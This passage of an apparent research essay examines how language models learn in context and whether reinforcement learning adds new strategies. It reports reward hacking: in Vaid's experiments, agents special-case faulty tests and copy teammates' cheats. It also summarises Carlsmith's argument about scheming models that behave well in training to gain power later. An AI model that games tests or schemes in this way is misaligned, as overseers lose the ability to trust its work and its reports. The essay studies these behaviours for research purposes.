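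This is a weak test because the reported variances of the functions and the noise are both 0.001. The nearest example carries its own noise, so copying it gives an average squared error of at least 0.002, while always guessing zero, the functions' overall mean, gives exactly 0.002. The closeness to Gaussian process regression is better evidence of real learning, but Gaussian process regression is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt. An attention head that mixes several nearby examples could approximate it, so the result rules out only the simplest kind of lookup.

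The researchers also tested which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. For functions of one input, the most jagged kernel did, even when the true function was smooth. But jagged kernels allow a wider range of outputs, so almost any prediction looks reasonable under them, and the test also favoured jagged kernels for predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. After the researchers corrected for this, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the models' predictions better, though the predictions still leaned towards functions whose outputs change over short distances. With three or four inputs, the smoothest kernel fitted best even without the correction.

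Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on smooth functions brought the 8-billion-weight model's errors on new functions closer to those of Gaussian process regression. At least some of the model's expectations about functions are therefore easy to change without building a new learning procedure, as we would expect if the model used a general fitting method with adjustable settings.

### Learning across tasks in one prompt

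A prompt can change such expectations too. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) put several learning tasks in a row and measured whether text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, learned the later ones better. In one experiment, the prompt described five machines, each turning an input into an output by a different linear rule, and gave five examples per machine. They chose slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100 because the model initially predicted positive outputs that rose with the input.

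Over 100 simulations, the model's error fell both within each task and from one task to the next. Seeing one more task reduced the error about 43% as much as seeing one more example of the same task. To measure what the model predicted before each task, the researchers had it generate outputs for 20 inputs without any examples from that task. After two tasks the generated lines sloped downwards, and after three their intercepts had moved towards −100.

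Suppose the first example from a fifth machine is 10→−120, and the next input is 50. One point isn't enough to work out the slope, but a learner that has seen four earlier machines with slopes near −2 can predict −200.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same effect with two-armed bandits. The model played ten rounds in each of five imaginary casinos. Before the first casino, it predicted an average payout of 545 points, with enormous variation. By the end it predicted about 6.5, close to the real range. Its choices also improved, and after four casinos it did about as well as a rule that always picks the machine with the higher estimated payout.

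The model also picked the better-looking machine more consistently in later casinos, and became slightly less reluctant to try uncertain ones. The researchers describe this as a change in its learning strategy. But a fixed strategy could also produce greedier choices once the model has a better estimate of the range of payouts. For example, a player who thinks payouts vary by thousands may dismiss a ten-point lead as noise, then act on it after learning that payouts rarely exceed twenty.

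On 42 real datasets, again with five examples per task, seeing earlier tasks improved the model's predictions enough to match Bayesian linear regression. Most of the improvement was in the first guess, before the model had any examples of the current task, largely because it had learned the range of plausible outputs. Earlier tasks helped more when they resembled the current one. Bayesian averaging would produce all of these results if it covered families of tasks as well as single tasks, since each completed task is evidence about the family. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the model replaces one learning algorithm with another.

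### One flexible procedure or several

Changing the bigram prediction steers Qwen3-1.7B in one setting and not in the other. This is the strongest evidence for selection, but a single procedure that fits weights to the last few symbols would behave the same way. Suppose each urn were 98% one colour and the person switched urns a quarter of the time. After red, red, blue, the full history would give red a 29% chance, and the last ball alone would give 27%. A fitted n-gram method would put nearly all its weight on the last ball, so changing the bigram prediction would be almost the same as changing the method's own prediction.

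The n-gram prediction affected the answer in both settings, which also favours the view that the model uses one flexible procedure within this family of tasks. A mixture of procedures is more likely across families. Gao and Gao's circuit for labelling sentences, found in a larger model of the same series, matches classes and copies labels. Copying alone could not produce the graded probabilities that the sequences discussed here require. The two tasks may still share components, such as heads that find earlier occurrences of a pattern, but nobody seems to have tested this.

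An experiment on the urns could distinguish selection between procedures from the use of a single procedure. Researchers would give a model a long sequence from the slow, noisy urns, ending in red, red, blue, after which it should give red a probability of about 53%. They would then insert activations from a fast, clear sequence that uses different symbols, so that the activations could not carry over weights fitted to red and blue. If the activations carried a signal to use only the last symbol, the probability of red should fall to 36%, which the model could calculate only from its own sequence of balls. Researchers would also have to move from one setting to the other in small steps. A sudden change in which components determine the answer would indicate a choice between procedures, while a gradual change would suggest a single procedure with an adjustable window.

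The leading models are far larger than those researchers have probed in this way. Yijia Dai and colleagues ran their main interventions on a model with 1.7 billion weights and repeated some of them on one with 4 billion, with similar results. But small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. When Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the machine experiment on three smaller versions of GPT-3, none learned across tasks. Of five open models, only one did, and it had 30 billion weights, fewer than some of those that failed.

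## What follows for the range of strategies a model can choose

The way a model reaches its answers limits which answers it can give. In the earlier prompt 1→2, 2→12, 3→6, 4→14, the rule doubles odd numbers and adds ten to even ones, so the correct answers for 6 and 9 are 16 and 18. Lookup can return an output from the prompt, such as 14 from the nearest example, or a continuation stored in the model's weights during training. A model that averages over "double" and "add ten", each of which fits half the examples, will split its probability between 12 and 16 for the input 6, and between 18 and 19 for the input 9. A model that selects one of these rules will get only one of the two inputs right. A model that searches and combines the rules will get both right, as will one that averages with a prior that already includes the combined rule.

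### Twenty strategies or twenty parts

Suppose a network's weights store 20 complete strategies. A selector then has 20 options. An averager can weight the 20 in endlessly many ways, but each of its predictions is still a mixture of theirs. Now suppose the weights store 20 parts instead, such as "double" or "take the last digit", and the model can string any five of them together, with repeats. That gives

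$$20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$$

sequences. A 21st strategy would add one option to the selector's list, while a 21st part would add 884,101 sequences.

In practice, a model can't test most of the 3.2 million sequences. Many are duplicates, since adding 2 and then 3 is the same as adding 3 and then 2. Running one five-step sequence on four examples takes 20 operations, so running all of them takes 64 million, or 640 million tokens if the model writes ten tokens per operation. The model therefore needs hints about where to search. If it could tell after each step whether that step was right, 100 tests would be enough, 20 for each of the five steps. Without that feedback, the search depends on which sequences the model's training leads it to propose first.

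A model might find the right procedure and still have no grounds for preferring it. If a wrong sequence has a one-in-twenty chance of matching any given example, about 20 wrong sequences will match all four examples by luck and score as well as the correct one. With six examples, probably no wrong sequence would match them all.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In written reasoning, the strategy a model proposes first depends heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new strategies or makes existing ones more likely.

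The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is 92%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but pass@128 has fallen to 50%. The model has become more reliable overall but can solve fewer problems. If training had added strategies without removing any, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get, at least until both have solved everything.

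Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both were given many attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers also read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though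 the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions widened the range of problems it could solve.

The training method helps explain this. As in ORBIT, it scores each attempt against the group's average. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from it, even though these are the problems that most need a new strategy.

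Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got around this with partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe*. In their puzzles, the model must write a program, in an invented language, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A four-billion-weight Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family within 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but it had improved the model enough for a pass-or-fail reward to work. With that reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a strategy the base model practically never used. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions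 and some new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed an unconventional solution.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved. Learning from a teacher can widen a model's range without reinforcement learning, so the gain does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

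### Parts without combinations

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the base model can already do. Qu's experiment is a small version of the 20 parts. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Starting from 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G.

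Qu taught three small models F and G separately until they made almost no mistakes on either. None solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two still solved none. The third, Gemma, improved to 48% on average, apparently because it had occasionally solved a training problem (6 of 2,000, given 64 attempts at each). The table shows how one of the two that failed, Qwen3-1.7B, did when it saw some worked combinations first.

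| Worked combinations seen first | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Training with 100 combinations widened the set of problems the model could solve, while training with 300 mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. A model can have all the parts it needs but be unable to combine them, so the figure of 3.2 million sequences overstates what a model with 20 parts can do.

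*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that, on questions that mix stored facts with facts in the prompt, reinforcement learning builds new combined strategies only if the model has first mastered the separate skills. Qu's results suggest a looser requirement. Models that failed nearly every isolated test of G still reached 17 to 40% on combinations after 300 worked examples and reinforcement learning. They had evidently learned to use G inside a sequence but not by itself.

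### The latest comparisons

Recent studies mostly find that ordinary reinforcement learning makes existing strategies more reliable. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. The trained models gained mainly by finishing within the token limit and making fewer mistakes. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly reports that a base model, given 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that training had fixed, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

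Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few tokens account for much of the improvement from RL. They had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the full gain. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so most of the benefit is possible without losing the base model's variety. The few substituted tokens can still matter a great deal, because everything the base model writes afterwards depends on them.

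Agents that act over many turns are the main exception. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, training raised a small model's pass@8 from 61.6% to 72.4%. But with only a quarter of the usual moves, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model. Given identical positions, the trained model chose the better move only 43% of the time, but 66% of the time immediately after a mistake. Training had made it better at recovering from mistakes, which is close to the revision step of a search.

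Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained agent's individual actions were plausible under the base model, although the base model was very unlikely to produce the whole run. If a successful run needs 50 particular actions and the base model would choose each with a probability of 80%, it would complete the run about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that probability to 98%, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. The strategy is then new in practice to anyone using the model, even though the base model could already produce each action.

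Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to use each strategy it has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and it reached at least 95% accuracy on harder puzzles. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60%. No new method appeared in any run. This is algorithm selection in the strict sense, and researchers can see it in the model's written output.

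These results do not show that a model's strategies form a fixed set. Pass@k scores complete attempts, and one attempt can contain a written search that rejects several procedures. If a base model can already search this way, it could still construct a new procedure for each prompt, even if reinforcement learning does not enable it to solve any new problems. The studies also use models with at most 32 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading models and usually receive far less training.

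### Cheating that appears when a teammate cheats

A model can also have a strategy within its range that almost never appears when the model is evaluated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by returning the wrong answer that the faulty test required. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

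When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of that difference could have other causes, since seeing six honest neighbours fail also raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The experiments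 with planted records are better causal evidence because Vaid could change one line at a time. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected", and nearly all did when it was labelled "accepted".

Vaid considers two possible explanations, that the record gives agents permission to cheat or that it shows them how. One result favours permission. When agents working alone with no cheat to copy were told only that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Those 30 were already able to cheat, and one sentence was enough to prompt them to do it. But agents also copied cheats that had been rejected, which suggests that the example helps too. In that case the agents were partly using lookup, because the record supplied a strategy they might not have thought of.

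Neither explanation requires a search over algorithms. Returning the answer a test expects is an old trick, and the record contained both the trick and evidence that it worked. Some agents may still have searched, because they could run the visible tests, see a legitimate solution fail and revise it. Showing this would have required tracing how agents arrived at their cheats, but Vaid mainly measured whether the submitted code cheated.

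The experiments show how much a test can miss even if a model only selects among strategies it already has. Developers who tested each agent alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%. To find what that test missed, they would have needed to vary what the agents saw other agents do, as well as the programming problems.

### Tests of procedures that do not exist yet

Search makes it harder to test all the strategies a model might use. If a model chooses among 20 strategies equally often, 100 tests have less than a 1% chance of missing any particular one, and developers can retrain the model if one turns out to be harmful. If it can build 3.2 million sequences, even 100,000 tests that each trigger a different one cover only about 3% of them. After its release, the model may assemble a procedure unlike any the developers saw. Even if the part of the model that searches behaves well, the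 procedures it finds may not, as Hubinger also concluded in his argument about minimal circuits.

This argument is strongest when the score leaves out something people care about. In Vaid's problems, a program that special-cases the faulty test gets a higher score than any honest program, so a search guided by the visible tests would favour cheating. If the score also penalised breaking the rules, the search would reject harmful procedures nobody had seen before. So developers don't need to test every procedure if they can find out how the model scores them. This is hard when the score exists only as activations, and somewhat easier when the model writes down its reasons.

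One reply is that search uses computation that training might not leave free. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a similar argument about schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its goal before it can start on the task. Carlsmith supposes that this reasoning takes at least ten steps in a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 in sequence, or about 0.1% of the computation. A schemer may have a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most 0.0001% of a very large model's weights. On these figures, training should favour models that do not scheme.

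Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy. A network could do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or remember its conclusion instead of working it out every time. Training may also be too imprecise for a difference of 0.1% to matter. Searching takes much more computation than ten steps of reasoning. Testing 100 complete five-step procedures on four examples, one after another, would take 2,000 steps, a fifth of the 10,000 that Carlsmith assumes. But a penalty on computation mainly removes reasoning that does not improve the result, and a search can greatly improve the result on a hard problem. Users will even pay for search in written reasoning, as the $100,000 attacks on ciphers show. Carlsmith suggests that developers could limit a model's computing time or make it plan in text that people can read, but warns that such measures could make the model less competitive.

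### Training the choice itself

Developers can also try to train a model to prefer certain strategies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned such a preference from rewards alone, but these preferences do not always carry over to new tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning taught models to solve puzzles about strings of symbols by derivation, but that they went back to trying possibilities one by one on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Adding a related type of puzzle to the training restored derivation on the unfamiliar ones.

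In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found a similar contrast in alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. Working with older Claude models, they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

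The direct training seems to have changed how the model responded to one kind of case. The training on advice and principles may have changed how the model judges many kinds of action. If a model used the same judgement to score candidate procedures in a search, the training could affect its choice among procedures that no developer had seen. The experiments do not establish this, because the model could also behave better in a new situation by recognising it as another ethical dilemma.

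A later document from the same company, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Alignment training may be the reason, but Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
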